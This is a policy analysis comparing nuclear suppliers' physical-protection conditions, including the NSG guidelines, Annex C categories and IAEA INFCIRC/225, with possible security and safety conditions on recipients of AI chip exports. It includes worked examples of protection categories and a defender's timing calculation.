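# Nuclear physical-protection conditions of supply as a precedent for conditions on AI recipients

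## Nuclear supply conditions and AI chip exports: the background

Countries that export nuclear material and equipment set physical-protection conditions of supply, which require customers to guard what they receive against theft and sabotage. The required standard is based on recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most export controls depend on who the buyer is and what the goods are for, but physical-protection conditions apply even when the buyer's purposes are not in doubt, and they concern how the buyer secures its own sites.

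Governments now also license exports of advanced AI chips, and the United States has begun to ask some buyers how they will secure the chips. The nuclear trade has had a written requirement of this sort since the 1970s, so it is a natural place to look for a precedent. In the nuclear trade, the supplier is the exporting state and the recipient is the importing state, whereas the recipient of AI chips is often a company.

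### Theft and diversion

A nuclear weapon needs material that can sustain a very fast chain reaction, which for practical purposes means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), obtaining this material is the main constraint on building a bomb. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3.5 and 5 percent for a typical power reactor and to 90 percent or more for a purpose-made weapon. Uranium is considered highly enriched from 20 percent upward. Separating the isotopes is slow and expensive because they are so alike, so anyone who steals HEU avoids the hardest step.

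Reactors produce plutonium as they burn uranium. Extracting it from spent fuel (reprocessing) uses ordinary chemistry and is easier than enrichment, but the fuel is so radioactive that it must be handled remotely behind heavy shielding. That radiation also helps protect spent fuel from theft, a protection plutonium no longer has once it is separated.

A nuclear bomb requires only a small amount of material. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is roughly the amount at which a bomb can no longer be ruled out. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that this is a planning figure for inspectors, not the minimum needed for a bomb. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the world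 held about 550 metric tons of separated plutonium in 2024, or nearly 70,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities.

The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared bomb-maker could turn plutonium or HEU metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but would need three to twelve months if starting from low-enriched uranium. Both estimates assume that the necessary plants already exist and that the other parts of the weapon are ready. These assumptions overstate a terrorist group's capability more than a government's.

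Nuclear material could be misused by the recipient state or by someone who steals it from that state. A recipient state commits diversion if it buys reactor fuel for electricity and then uses the material for weapons. A thief could be a terrorist group or an employee with a buyer lined up. Saboteurs are grouped with thieves here, although they need not remove anything, since damaging a facility may be enough to release radioactivity.

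Governments have separate arrangements for diversion of nuclear material by a state and for theft. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection for verifying that a state has not diverted nuclear material. They deter the government through the risk of early detection. They do little against thieves, who have little reason to care if an inspector discovers the loss a month later. Physical protection, which is the government's responsibility, consists of the guards, barriers, alarms and access rules that stop thieves from getting in or getting away.

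States give the IAEA a right to inspect when they sign safeguards agreements, but they regard protection against theft as a sovereign matter. The agency has no legal authority over national protection programs, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes, and helps only on request. It publishes recommendations on physical protection, INFCIRC/225, which it first issued under that number in 1975 and last revised in 2011. These do not bind member states, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025), by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Many national regulators have told NTI or stated elsewhere that they follow the spirit of the recommendations but not necessarily their wording.

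So the IAEA cannot make a country guard its plutonium. A supplier cannot either, strictly speaking, but it can decline to ship.

### How the suppliers came to set conditions

Some conditions of supply are older than the physical-protection requirement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its parties to export nuclear material or specially designed equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply. From 1971 a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, worked out how to apply this rule. They drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export triggers safeguards and agreed on three conditions: no explosive use, IAEA safeguards, and the same terms for any re-export. All three conditions concern where the material ends up rather than how it is physically protected.

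On May 18, 1974, India exploded a nuclear device. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which draws on government archives, recounts that India built it with Canadian and American technology. Canada had supplied a research reactor without safeguards, partly because the deal predated the IAEA. In July 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff discussed bringing the main suppliers together, and Washington invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. The seven countries met in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

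The American invitation of 1974 already listed physical protection among the tentative aims. This is a little odd, because India's test involved a government using imported technology for an explosion, not theft, and better physical protection would not have stopped it. In a later account of itself, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the NSG briefly justifies the requirement on the grounds that effective protection can help prevent theft and illicit transfer.

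Physical protection also seems to have been easy to agree on. Stewart found that the suppliers settled most of the guidelines quickly, and the 1975 version already contained a physical-protection requirement. They disagreed over whether a recipient should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities or only on what it imported. France refused the wider demand and made clear from the outset that it would not agree to any formal institution. The guidelines that fifteen governments had the IAEA publish in February 1978 therefore did not require safeguards on all nuclear activities. The group then stopped meeting until 1991. It did not make such safeguards a condition for new exports to states without nuclear weapons until 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program.

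The Nuclear Suppliers Group has remained informal, as France wanted. It describes itself as a voluntary association not created by treaty, with no formal secretariat or general budget. Its 48 participating governments decide by consensus. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government commits to applying them through its own law.

Some recipients object to this way of making rules. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025) report in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* that developing countries have long complained of a "cartel" that withholds technology. Brazil, an NSG member, holds that technical cooperation should not be conditional on nuclear safety and security measures. This is an objection in principle to telling a recipient how to run its facilities. The NSG responds that most of its participants are also major importers and have to give the same assurances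 as everyone else.

### Who sets, who verifies and who licenses

The IAEA is not a member of the NSG and takes no part in its work. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the NSG's guidelines carry an IAEA document number (INFCIRC/254). The IAEA publishes the guidelines because governments ask it to.

When a power company wants to buy reactor fuel from abroad, the exporter applies for a licence to its own national authority, which decides under its country's law. If that country is in the NSG, the law should reflect the group's conditions, so the authority will want a written promise, called an assurance, from the recipient's government before the transfer. The authority then grants or refuses the licence. The NSG takes no collective decisions on licences. Once the fuel arrives, IAEA inspectors account for it under the recipient's safeguards agreement, but their job does not include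 assessing how well it is guarded.

The NSG sets the physical-protection condition but has no inspectors, and the IAEA's inspectors have no authority over physical protection. Only the supplier, or the IAEA at the recipient's invitation, can check that the recipient keeps its promise.

The NSG says, in an account reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programs. Those refusals were over diversion, so suppliers have probably refused few licences because of weak physical protection. The physical-protection condition may still have an effect, since a recipient that wants the fuel may improve its security before a supplier has to refuse.

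### AI chips, model weights and licences

A modern AI model is a neural network, which in practice is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set these numbers by training: they run enormous amounts of data through the network and adjust the weights little by little until it performs well. The arithmetic takes place on AI chips, specialized processors that grew out of the ones for computer graphics. Training a leading model can require thousands of them, wired together in a large data center. The finished weights are just a file. Whoever copies the file has the model, and has skipped the cost of training it, much as a thief with HEU has skipped enrichment. (The comparison soon runs out. A stolen file leaves the original where it was, and the thief still needs chips to run it.)

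Chips are the part of AI that a government can most easily control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large clusters of chips are detectable because they take up big buildings and use a lot of power. A seller can withhold a physical object from a particular buyer. Computing power is easy to measure. And a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Data, algorithms and trained models have few of these properties, since people can easily copy and share them. An appendix to the paper compares computing power with uranium.

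In the United States, exporters of controlled chips apply for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. The usual reason for licensing chip exports is rivalry between states. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that millions of advanced chips would speed up China's military modernization and help its AI companies take business from American ones.

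One argument for making a licence depend on what the buyer does inside its own data center is security. An honest company can still lose chips to smugglers, and a hostile government can copy its model weights or secretly use its machines over the internet. The licensing officer may therefore have judged the customer correctly and still have helped the wrong party. US officials have shown some interest in security conditions. A January 2025 rule offered a favored status to firms that met high trust and security criteria, according to Security Magazine's *Biden Administration proposes framework for AI chip exports*, and the trade publication All About Industries reported that on-site inspections by US authorities were under discussion for a later draft.

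The other argument is about safety, and it would hold even if nobody ever stole anything, because a well-guarded company might still train or release a dangerous model through carelessness. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments could use computing power to enforce prohibitions on reckless as well as malicious development. But they disagree among themselves about which measures, if any, are desirable, and they warn of threats to privacy and of too much power in too few hands. The general idea that chips give governments leverage would also need further argument to support a particular clause in an export licence.

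### Diversion conditions and conduct conditions

A diversion condition bars goods from going to certain users or being used for certain purposes. The January 2026 US policy on selling certain chips to China includes one. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must ensure that nobody will use the chips for military, intelligence or weapons-related purposes.

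A conduct condition governs how a legitimate recipient runs its own activities. For example, a state that buys reactor fuel must keep it under guard. It could keep every promise about peaceful use and still break this condition by leaving the fuel in an unlocked storeroom.

An AI security condition is a conduct condition on how the recipient guards chips, data centers and model weights against theft, tampering or unauthorized use. IAPS report that the same US policy requires the Chinese recipient to provide a security plan, which is a modest example. An AI safety condition is a conduct condition on how the recipient trains, tests and deploys its models. For example, a licence might require the buyer to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that fails.

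Some licence terms are neither diversion conditions nor conduct conditions. The US policy also restricts the seller, by capping the volume of chips it ships to China and Macau at half of what it ships to US customers. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes varying export rules according to the safety and security features that manufacturers build into the chips, so its conditions concern the product rather than the customer's conduct.

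Diversion and security can also overlap. A company that lets a forbidden user log in to its data center has a security failure and, in effect, a diversion. The nuclear condition also involves both, because suppliers want guards at a recipient's storeroom mainly so that the material does not reach a bomb-maker by another route. An AI safety condition has no such link to diversion, because it concerns what the rightful owner does with its own machines. The closer nuclear equivalent would be the rules for preventing reactor accidents, which are separate from protection against theft.

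All this makes the nuclear case worth examining, but a requirement can remain in guidelines for decades without changing anything at a single site. Does the nuclear trade have a working conduct condition, meaning that recipients guard their material differently because a supplier insisted? If so, what can anyone who wants to ask something similar of AI chip buyers learn from the record?

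## What the supplier guidelines require of a recipient

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines set out the physical-protection condition in paragraph 3 of Part 1 and a four-page annex. Part 1 covers material, equipment and technology made for nuclear use. Part 2, which covers industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, has no equivalent paragraph.

### Paragraph 3, clause by clause

Under clause (a) in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), all nuclear materials and facilities on the trigger list should have enough physical protection to prevent unauthorized use and handling. The levels of protection should be consistent with the IAEA's recommendations, particularly INFCIRC/225. The word "should" fits the guidelines' status, since they are not legally binding. The guidelines do not apply if a country receives, within twelve months, less than 500 kilograms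 of natural uranium or less than 50 "effective grams" of fissile material (a measure that gives less weight to low-enriched uranium).

Read literally, clause (a) covers everything of a listed type in the recipient country, whether imported or made there. Suppliers have probably never meant that. The version in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (2000) had a separate paragraph that extended the condition to plants a recipient built for itself with supplied enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water technology. That paragraph would have been largely unnecessary if clause (a) already covered those plants. It is no longer in the guidelines, so supplier and recipient have to settle the scope between themselves.

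They also have to settle which edition of INFCIRC/225 applies, because clause (a) gives no revision number. Paragraph 13, on what suppliers should promote in general, adds "as amended from time to time" after INFCIRC/225, but paragraph 3 does not. A recipient could therefore argue that it accepted only the edition it knew, and a supplier could argue that the recipient also accepted later revisions. According to the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI), the IAEA was revising the 2011 edition in 2025, with drafting meetings planned for that August and October.

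Clause (b) makes the recipient's government responsible for carrying out the protective measures. The recipient decides how to guard the material, and the supplier posts no guards and has no say in the daily running of the site. But the level of protection on which those measures are based should be "the subject of an agreement between supplier and recipient". The two governments have more room to raise that level than to lower it, because Annex C sets a minimum and paragraph 4(e) reserves each supplier's right to add conditions.

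Clause (b) gives the supplier no right to visit and does not require the recipient to report, so a supplier that wants to see the storeroom must negotiate access separately. Paragraph 3 also lacks the fallback that paragraph 4 provides for safeguards. Under paragraph 4, if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, the two governments should work out another form of verification, and a recipient that rejects it should let the supplier take the goods back.

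Under clause (c), the parties should in each case make special arrangements that clearly define who is responsible for the goods during transport. Material in transit passes from one guard force to another, often at a border, and without such an arrangement each side could assume the other was guarding it.

The guidelines mention "formal governmental assurances" in paragraphs 2 and 4, on explosive use and safeguards, but not in paragraph 3, on physical protection. However, in its account of itself, which the IAEA circulates as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group says suppliers should authorize a transfer only after receiving formal assurances in line with paragraphs 2 to 4. If the recipient passes the goods on, the next recipient has to give the same assurances, including the one on physical protection.

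### How the clause arose, and what changed in 2013

The clause is about as old as INFCIRC/225. The earlier exporters' group, the Zangger Committee, reached its understandings in 1972 and published them in September 1974 with no condition on physical protection. It has not added one since. A committee paper of March 2026, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), lists the same three conditions of supply. The committee omitted physical protection because its job is to interpret a treaty rule that makes safeguards the only condition of export.

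The Nuclear Suppliers Group was not limited by that rule, and its early members included states outside the treaty. Their 1975 text already contained the clause, and they later made the text public through identical or near-identical letters to the IAEA. The first letters, dated January 11, 1978, came from both sides of the Cold War. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States* (1978), a register the agency has kept up since, lists the United States, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Poland and East Germany among the senders. More letters arrived while the group was not meeting, including from Finland in 1980, Greece in 1984 and Spain in 1988.

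A shared clause also served a commercial purpose. In the notes that accompanied the 2000 text, each government referred to the need "to remove non-proliferation assurances from the field of commercial competition". Guards and fences cost the buyer money, so a supplier that alone insisted on them could lose the sale to one that did not. Suppliers therefore had a reason to want a common requirement, whether or not it was a good one.

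For decades, though, the suppliers set the standard themselves. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013), which is Revision 12 of the guidelines, shows the old and new wording side by side. In the old clause (a), the suppliers said they had agreed the levels of protection among themselves, "taking account of international recommendations". The clause did not name INFCIRC/225, which was at most an influence on what they had agreed. At their 2013 meeting in Prague, the members replaced that sentence with a reference to the IAEA's recommendations. Any change to the guidelines needs unanimous consent, so every member accepted this one.

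The change may not have added much to the recipient's duty, because Annex C already contained detailed criteria. Its larger effect is on who writes the standard. A recipient can now look to a public document that international experts prepare under the IAEA, an agency to which most recipients belong. The group admits that non-members resent requirements made without them, and the new wording partly addresses that complaint. However, the table that specifies how much protection each kind of material needs is still in Annex C, and only the suppliers can update it.

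The 2013 wording is almost certainly still in force. According to *Guidelines*, a page on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's website, the members post agreed changes online each year and send a consolidated text to the IAEA every three years. Each government decides whether to act on the annual changes or the consolidated text. Slides by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) list the latest consolidated text as Revision 15, which the IAEA published on April 21, 2026, with physical protection still in paragraph 3. The July 2023 version of that paragraph differs from the 2013 version only in spelling and in how it writes out abbreviations. The group's history, updated in April 2026, lists no amendment to the paragraph after the Prague one.

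### The minimum measures in Annex C

Annex C grades nuclear material into three categories and sets minimum measures for each, using the firmer verb "shall". Category III material has the lightest requirements. Its holder must use and store it in an area with controlled access. The sender, recipient and carrier must make arrangements before any shipment. If the shipment crosses a border, the parties under each state's jurisdiction must also agree on when, where and how responsibility for it transfers.

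Category II material must be in a protected area, meaning one with a physical barrier, few entrances, all controlled, and constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices. The recipient may substitute an area with equivalent protection. The transport rules are the same as for Category III.

For Category I material, access to the area must also be limited to people whose trustworthiness the authorities have determined, and the guards must be in close communication with a response force. These measures are meant to detect and prevent any assault, unauthorized entry or unauthorized removal of material. During transport, escorts must watch the shipment constantly and be able to reach a response force.

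These requirements are not very specific. Annex C does not specify how many guards are needed, how high the fence must be or how quickly help must arrive. To design a system, the recipient has to turn to INFCIRC/225, which the annex describes as a "useful basis" for doing so.

The category depends on the type and amount of material. For uranium, the table lists kilograms of uranium-235, not total uranium. Uranium-233, an isotope that reactors make from thorium, can also sustain a chain reaction.

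| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 500 g or less |
| Uranium-233, unirradiated | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g, less than 2 kg | 500 g or less |
| Uranium-235 at 20% enrichment or more, unirradiated | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg, less than 5 kg | 1 kg or less |
| Uranium-235 at 10% to just under 20%, unirradiated | – | 10 kg or more | Less than 10 kg |
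| Uranium-235 above natural level but under 10%, unirradiated | – | – | 10 kg or more |
| Irradiated fuel made from natural or depleted uranium, thorium, or fuel under 10% fissile | – | All | – |

Material below Category III, including natural uranium, needs only "prudent management practice". Category I, the highest, starts at a quarter of a significant quantity (the IAEA's estimate of the amount needed for a bomb) for plutonium and a fifth for highly enriched uranium. These low thresholds seem sensible, since a thief might steal from several sites, or from the same site more than once.

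The table categorizes equipment and facilities by the nuclear material they contain, so a reactor vessel delivered without fuel comes under clause (a) but has no category in the table.

### A worked example: fuel for a research reactor

Suppose a research reactor orders fresh fuel at 93 percent enrichment containing 6 kilograms of uranium-235. The fuel holds about 6.5 kilograms of uranium, which one person could carry. It exceeds the 5-kilogram threshold for Category I, so the operator needs vetted staff, guards in contact with a response force, and escorts for the delivery, as well as the barrier, controlled entrances and constant surveillance.

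Suppose the operator redesigns the core to run on fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, just under the 20 percent line, so that no quantity of the fuel reaches Category I. A core with 8 kilograms of uranium-235, spread through about 40 kilograms of uranium, contains more of the fissile isotope than before but is in Category III, where an area with controlled access is enough. If the core needs 12 kilograms of uranium-235 (about 61 kilograms of uranium), it passes the 10-kilogram line into Category II. The operator then needs the protected area, but Annex C still does not require it to vet staff or arrange escorts.

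The condition thus gives recipients some reason to hold less dangerous material, since the measures then cost less. The requirements also rise abruptly at set thresholds. For example, Annex C requires a fence for an operator with 10 kilograms at 19.75 percent, but not for one with 9.9 kilograms. The annex does not specify whether stocks in separate buildings count together.

Use in a reactor can change the fuel's category, usually to a lower one. Because radiation helps protect spent fuel from theft, the state may treat fuel that was in Category I or II when fresh as one category lower while its unshielded dose rate at one metre is above 100 rads an hour. An hour at that distance would give a person about the dose at which radiation sickness begins. The 93 percent fuel can therefore drop from Category I to II when it comes out of the reactor, and the 12-kilogram core from II to III. The 8-kilogram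 core stays in III because the reduction applies only to the two higher categories.

The reduction is temporary because the fuel's radioactivity fades. Once the dose rate falls to 100 rads an hour or less, the fuel counts as unirradiated again. If the old 93 percent core still contains 5 kilograms of uranium-235, it returns to Category I, possibly years after the reactor last used it. The reduction also assumes that the radiation would deter a thief.

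Ordinary power-reactor fuel, by contrast, moves to a higher category once irradiated. Fresh fuel at 4 percent enrichment is never above Category III, but the table then puts it in Category II, presumably because it now contains plutonium. Oddly, a spent power-reactor assembly therefore ranks above the spent 12-kilogram research core. The suppliers let states assign this low-enriched spent fuel to a different category after considering the circumstances.

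### Named authorities, and all states

Under the guidelines, suppliers should also ask recipients to identify the agencies responsible for ensuring adequate protection and for coordinating the response if someone takes or misuses material. Both sides should name contact points for transport and other shared concerns. This is a modest request, but it means that a supplier knows whom to call with a concern and that a recipient government cannot leave it unclear which ministry is responsible.

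Annex C covers more recipients than the guidelines in general do. Paragraph 1 applies the basic principles to transfers to states without nuclear weapons, and extends only the controls on retransfer to all states. Annex C, however, applies the physical-protection requirements "to all States", which almost certainly includes the nuclear-weapon states, though it doesn't name them. A supplier selling reactor fuel to France or China should therefore agree on levels of protection with the buyer, even though it need not ask for safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities.

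### Sorting the other conditions

Paragraph 3 is one of several conditions of supply. Most are clearly either diversion conditions or conduct conditions, but a couple are hard to classify.

| Condition | Paragraph | Exports covered | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear explosive use | 2 | All trigger-list goods | Diversion |
| IAEA safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities | 4 | All trigger-list goods, to states without nuclear weapons | Diversion |
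| Same assurances from any later recipient; supplier's consent for sensitive retransfers | 9 | All trigger-list goods | Diversion |
| Agreed arrangements for reprocessing, storage, alteration and use | 8 | Weapons-usable material and plants that produce it | Both |
| No enrichment above 20% | 7(a) | Enrichment plants, equipment and technology | Both |
| Physical protection at agreed levels | 3 and Annex C | All trigger-list goods | Conduct |
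| Commitment to agreed protection standards | 6(a)(v) | Enrichment and reprocessing | Conduct |
| Security at least equal to the supplier's | 7(f) | Enrichment | Conduct |
| Commitment to IAEA safety standards | 6(a)(vi) | Enrichment and reprocessing | Conduct |

Under paragraph 7(a), the supplier of an enrichment plant should seek a legally binding promise that nobody will modify or run the plant to produce uranium enriched above 20 percent. The rule governs how the recipient operates its own plant, and the recipient can break it without building a weapon, but its only purpose is to keep the plant from producing weapons material. The suppliers have tightened the rule over time. Under the 2000 text, a recipient could exceed 20 percent if the supplier consented. The later text has no such exception, and under it suppliers should also try to design the plant, as far as practicable, so that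 it cannot exceed the limit.

Paragraph 7(f) is the most demanding security condition in the guidelines. Before transferring enrichment technology, suppliers should "satisfy themselves" that the recipient's security is equivalent or superior to their own. The supplier therefore has to judge the recipient's security, which is difficult from a distance, whereas paragraph 3 lets it accept a promise. The benchmark is the supplier's own practice instead of an international recommendation. The clause applies to technology and facilities, so it extends beyond the stocks of material that the category table covers.

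Paragraph 6(a) lists criteria that a recipient must meet before suppliers sell it enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology. The criteria were in the guidelines by Revision 10, which the IAEA (2011) published in July of that year. In 2000 the suppliers had promised only to "exercise restraint" over such sales. One criterion, 6(a)(v), is a commitment to mutually agreed standards of physical protection based on current international guidelines. It overlaps with paragraph 3 but is stricter in form, because a supplier should refuse the sale if the recipient has not made this commitment.

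The next criterion, 6(a)(vi), is that the recipient has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and adheres to the accepted safety conventions. This clause looks most like a precedent for AI safety conditions, but it covers enrichment and reprocessing, not the sale of power reactors, the kind of plant whose accidents people fear most. For reactors, the suppliers recognize in paragraph 15 that safety features in design and construction are important. This advises suppliers and designers but puts no condition on the buyer.

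Paragraph 13 is about physical security, but it is not a condition either. In it, suppliers undertake to promote cooperation in exchanging security information, protecting material in transit and recovering stolen items. They should also encourage states to join the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, the main treaty on the subject, and to implement INFCIRC/225. Neither recommendation was in the corresponding paragraph in 2000.

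### Is guarding only diversion by another name?

One could object that physical protection does not belong in the conduct column, because suppliers want guards mainly to keep material from bomb-makers. On this view, paragraph 3 is another diversion condition, aimed at thieves instead of governments, and does not show that suppliers are willing to regulate a recipient's conduct as such.

The guidelines give the objection considerable support. The stated purpose of physical protection in Annex C is to prevent unauthorized use and handling of material, with no mention of accidents. The category table ranks material largely by its usefulness in a bomb, which is why 6.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium need vetted staff but 40 kilograms enriched to 19.75 percent do not. The Nuclear Suppliers Group itself says its members widened the guidelines in 2002 to counter the "diversion" of nuclear exports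 to terrorism. Paragraph 10 now bars transfers that might be diverted to terrorism, while the 2000 version of the principle covered only the spread of nuclear weapons.

A recipient government can break its physical-protection promise under paragraph 3 without losing any material, for instance by letting an unvetted technician into a Category I store. It can also keep the promise and still lose material to a gang that overpowers the guards. An honest government can honor a no-weapons pledge by doing nothing, but guarding material requires wages, equipment and attention every year that the material is there.

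The suppliers have treated conditions on physical protection as separable from conditions against diversion. Annex C, which sets levels of physical protection, applies to nuclear-weapon states, which already have bombs but could still have material stolen. In 2008 the group set aside its main condition against diversion, safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear activities, so that its members could supply India's safeguarded civil facilities. According to the account that the IAEA circulated in 2026, transfers to India still had to meet all the other provisions of the guidelines, including the physical-protection requirement in paragraph 3.

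Physical protection is a condition on the recipient's conduct meant to prevent diversion, and that purpose limits what the precedent can support. Exporters have agreed to ask how a recipient runs its sites, but nearly always where a lapse could lead to the diversion of weapons material or the means of making it. The safety commitment in 6(a)(vi) is the one clear exception.

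## What the IAEA recommendations ask for

INFCIRC/225, to which the suppliers' Annex C refers recipients, mostly describes how to work out the number of guards and the response times a site needs. It does not set these figures either. A government decides what kind of attacker its sites must withstand and assesses how bad a successful attack would be. The sites then build a protection system to match and test it.

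The current edition of the IAEA's recommendations, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), covers the state's general duties, theft, sabotage and transport. Its recommendations use the word "should". The IAEA's implementation guide, *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2018), explains that "should" indicates a consensus that states need to take the measure "or equivalent alternative measures". A site without a recommended fence may therefore still comply if it has something equally effective.

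### The government's part

Much of INFCIRC/225 concerns the government rather than the site. It recommends that the state pass laws on physical protection and appoint a regulator with enough money, staff and authority to enforce them. The regulator should be independent of the bodies that promote or use nuclear energy, which might be reluctant to close a reactor over a security lapse.

Each site's operator writes a security plan. The regulator should approve the plan before any nuclear material arrives and make compliance with it a condition of the operating licence. If the plan is weak, the state can withhold the licence or set a deadline for improvements. Inspectors should visit regularly, sometimes unannounced, and the state can suspend or revoke the licence of an operator that does not comply.

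A supplier that asks for protection in line with INFCIRC/225 is therefore asking for a functioning regulator as well as a well-guarded store. The supplier guidelines require less, since the recipient need only name the responsible agencies. A functioning regulator also helps the supplier, whose own officials cannot watch the site all year.

### The design basis threat

A threat assessment describes who might attack nuclear sites in the country, why, and with what capabilities. The state can use this assessment to develop a design basis threat, which describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons, tools and skills, and whether they have inside help. The state should have a design basis threat for Category I material and for sites where sabotage could release a great deal of radioactivity. For other material and sites, the threat assessment may be enough.

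Planners can treat risk as a product:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × consequences

The IAEA guide states that the probability of an attempted attack is very hard to estimate, and it allows planners to set that probability to 1. The result, called conditional risk, is an upper bound on the true risk. Planners can use it to compare two designs for a storage facility without estimating how likely an attempt is.

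Each state sets its own design basis threat and treats it as sensitive, since it would show an attacker what a site cannot withstand. Two countries could both follow INFCIRC/225 while one prepares for a pair of burglars and the other for a dozen trained fighters. In *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, a paper from about 2020, Bunn, Holgate and colleagues propose that every country protect its nuclear power plants and Category I material against at least a well-placed insider, a modest group of well-armed outsiders able to split into more than one team, and the two working together. They argue that the threat is global, so no country is safe enough to plan for less.

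Without such a minimum, a supplier and a recipient can agree on INFCIRC/225 and still have very different attackers in mind.

### Grading by theft and by sabotage

Under the graded approach, protection is stronger where a successful attack would do more harm. For theft, INFCIRC/225 uses the same three categories as Annex C. Sabotage needs a separate scale, because material that is useless for a bomb can still contaminate a town. The state sets one threshold for "unacceptable" radiological consequences and a higher one for "high" consequences. Analysts then estimate what each site could release if sabotage succeeded.

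A saboteur might scatter material with explosives, or disable a reactor's cooling system so that the fuel's own heat causes damage. The IAEA recommends placing any equipment or material whose sabotage could have high consequences in a "vital area" with its own barriers and access controls. A power station may therefore need strong protection even though its fresh fuel is only Category III.

INFCIRC/225 also addresses stocks in separate buildings, which Annex C does not. The operator may need to add the stocks together, or may agree with the regulator to protect one part of the site at a different level. Revision 5 is also more cautious than Annex C about moving spent fuel to a lower category because of its radioactivity. According to Bunn and colleagues, it advises states that face attackers willing to harm themselves to think carefully before lowering the category, unless the radiation would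 incapacitate a thief before the theft was complete.

### From the outer fence to the vault

Suppose a research reactor stores a Category I quantity of fresh fuel enriched to 93 percent. Someone approaching from the road first reaches the edge of the limited access area, where the site controls who enters. If the fuel were Category III, the site could store it inside this area.

The next layer is the protected area, which has a physical barrier and intrusion detection at its perimeter. Guards check people and vehicles for authorization and for prohibited items such as weapons or explosives. Only people the authorities have judged trustworthy may move around without an escort. Category II material could stay here.

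The protected area contains an inner area that has another barrier and that fewer people may enter. Vehicle barriers stand far enough from the building to stop a truck from ramming it. The fuel is in a hardened room or enclosure within the inner area.

Alarms from all these layers go to a central alarm station, normally inside the protected area. The site should staff the station day and night. When an alarm sounds, the staff check the cameras to decide whether the cause is an intruder or something harmless, such as an animal, and call the response force over dedicated lines. The alarm equipment should have an uninterruptible power supply and protection against tampering. For Category I material, the site also needs a way to keep these functions going in an emergency, such as a backup station. Guards patrol at random times so that outside observers cannot predict the patrols.

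This layering is called defence in depth. An attacker should need a different tool or skill at each barrier. Every route should also be comparably difficult, since a thick vault door is of little use if an attacker can break in through a thin roof.

### Response before completion

The barriers delay the attacker to give the response force time to act. The IAEA guide defines T0 as the moment a sensor first detects the attacker, TI as the moment the response force can interrupt the attack, and TC as the moment the attacker would finish it. The system works only if TI comes before TC.

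The figures below are invented for illustration. The first sensor is on the protected-area barrier, and the response force needs 10 minutes after an alarm: one to assess it, one to relay it and eight to get into position. The saboteur in this example only has to reach the fuel, while a thief also has to leave the site with it.

| Attacker's step | Minutes needed | Minutes left for a thief as the step begins | Minutes left for a saboteur as the step begins |
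|---|---|---|---|
| Outer fence and open ground | 2 | 19 | 14 |
| Protected-area barrier | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Run to the inner area | 1 | 16 | 11 |
| Inner-area wall | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Hardened room | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Collect the fuel | 2 | 5 | – |
| Leave the site | 3 | 3 | – |

If the sensor on the protected-area barrier works, the response force stops the thief with seven minutes to spare and the saboteur with two. If it fails and the first alarm comes from the hardened room, the force stops the thief with one minute to spare but arrives four minutes too late to stop the saboteur.

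Suppose the site can afford to add eight minutes of delay. Adding it at the hardened room increases each of these margins by eight minutes, but adding it at the outer fence changes none of them, because no sensor has detected the attacker yet. Delay before detection may deter some attackers, but it gives the response force no extra time, so the guide suggests placing barriers right behind sensors.

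Sensors sometimes miss intruders, so planners also work with probabilities. Suppose the sensor on the protected-area barrier catches 80 percent of intruders, the one at the hardened room catches 90 percent, and they fail independently. Either alarm gives the response force enough time to reach the thief, so the chance of a timely alarm is 1 − (0.2 × 0.1), or 98 percent. Only the first alarm gives it enough time to reach the saboteur, so that chance is 80 percent. If the force wins 90 percent of the time once it arrives, the overall chance of stopping the attack is about 88 percent for the thief and 72 percent for the saboteur.

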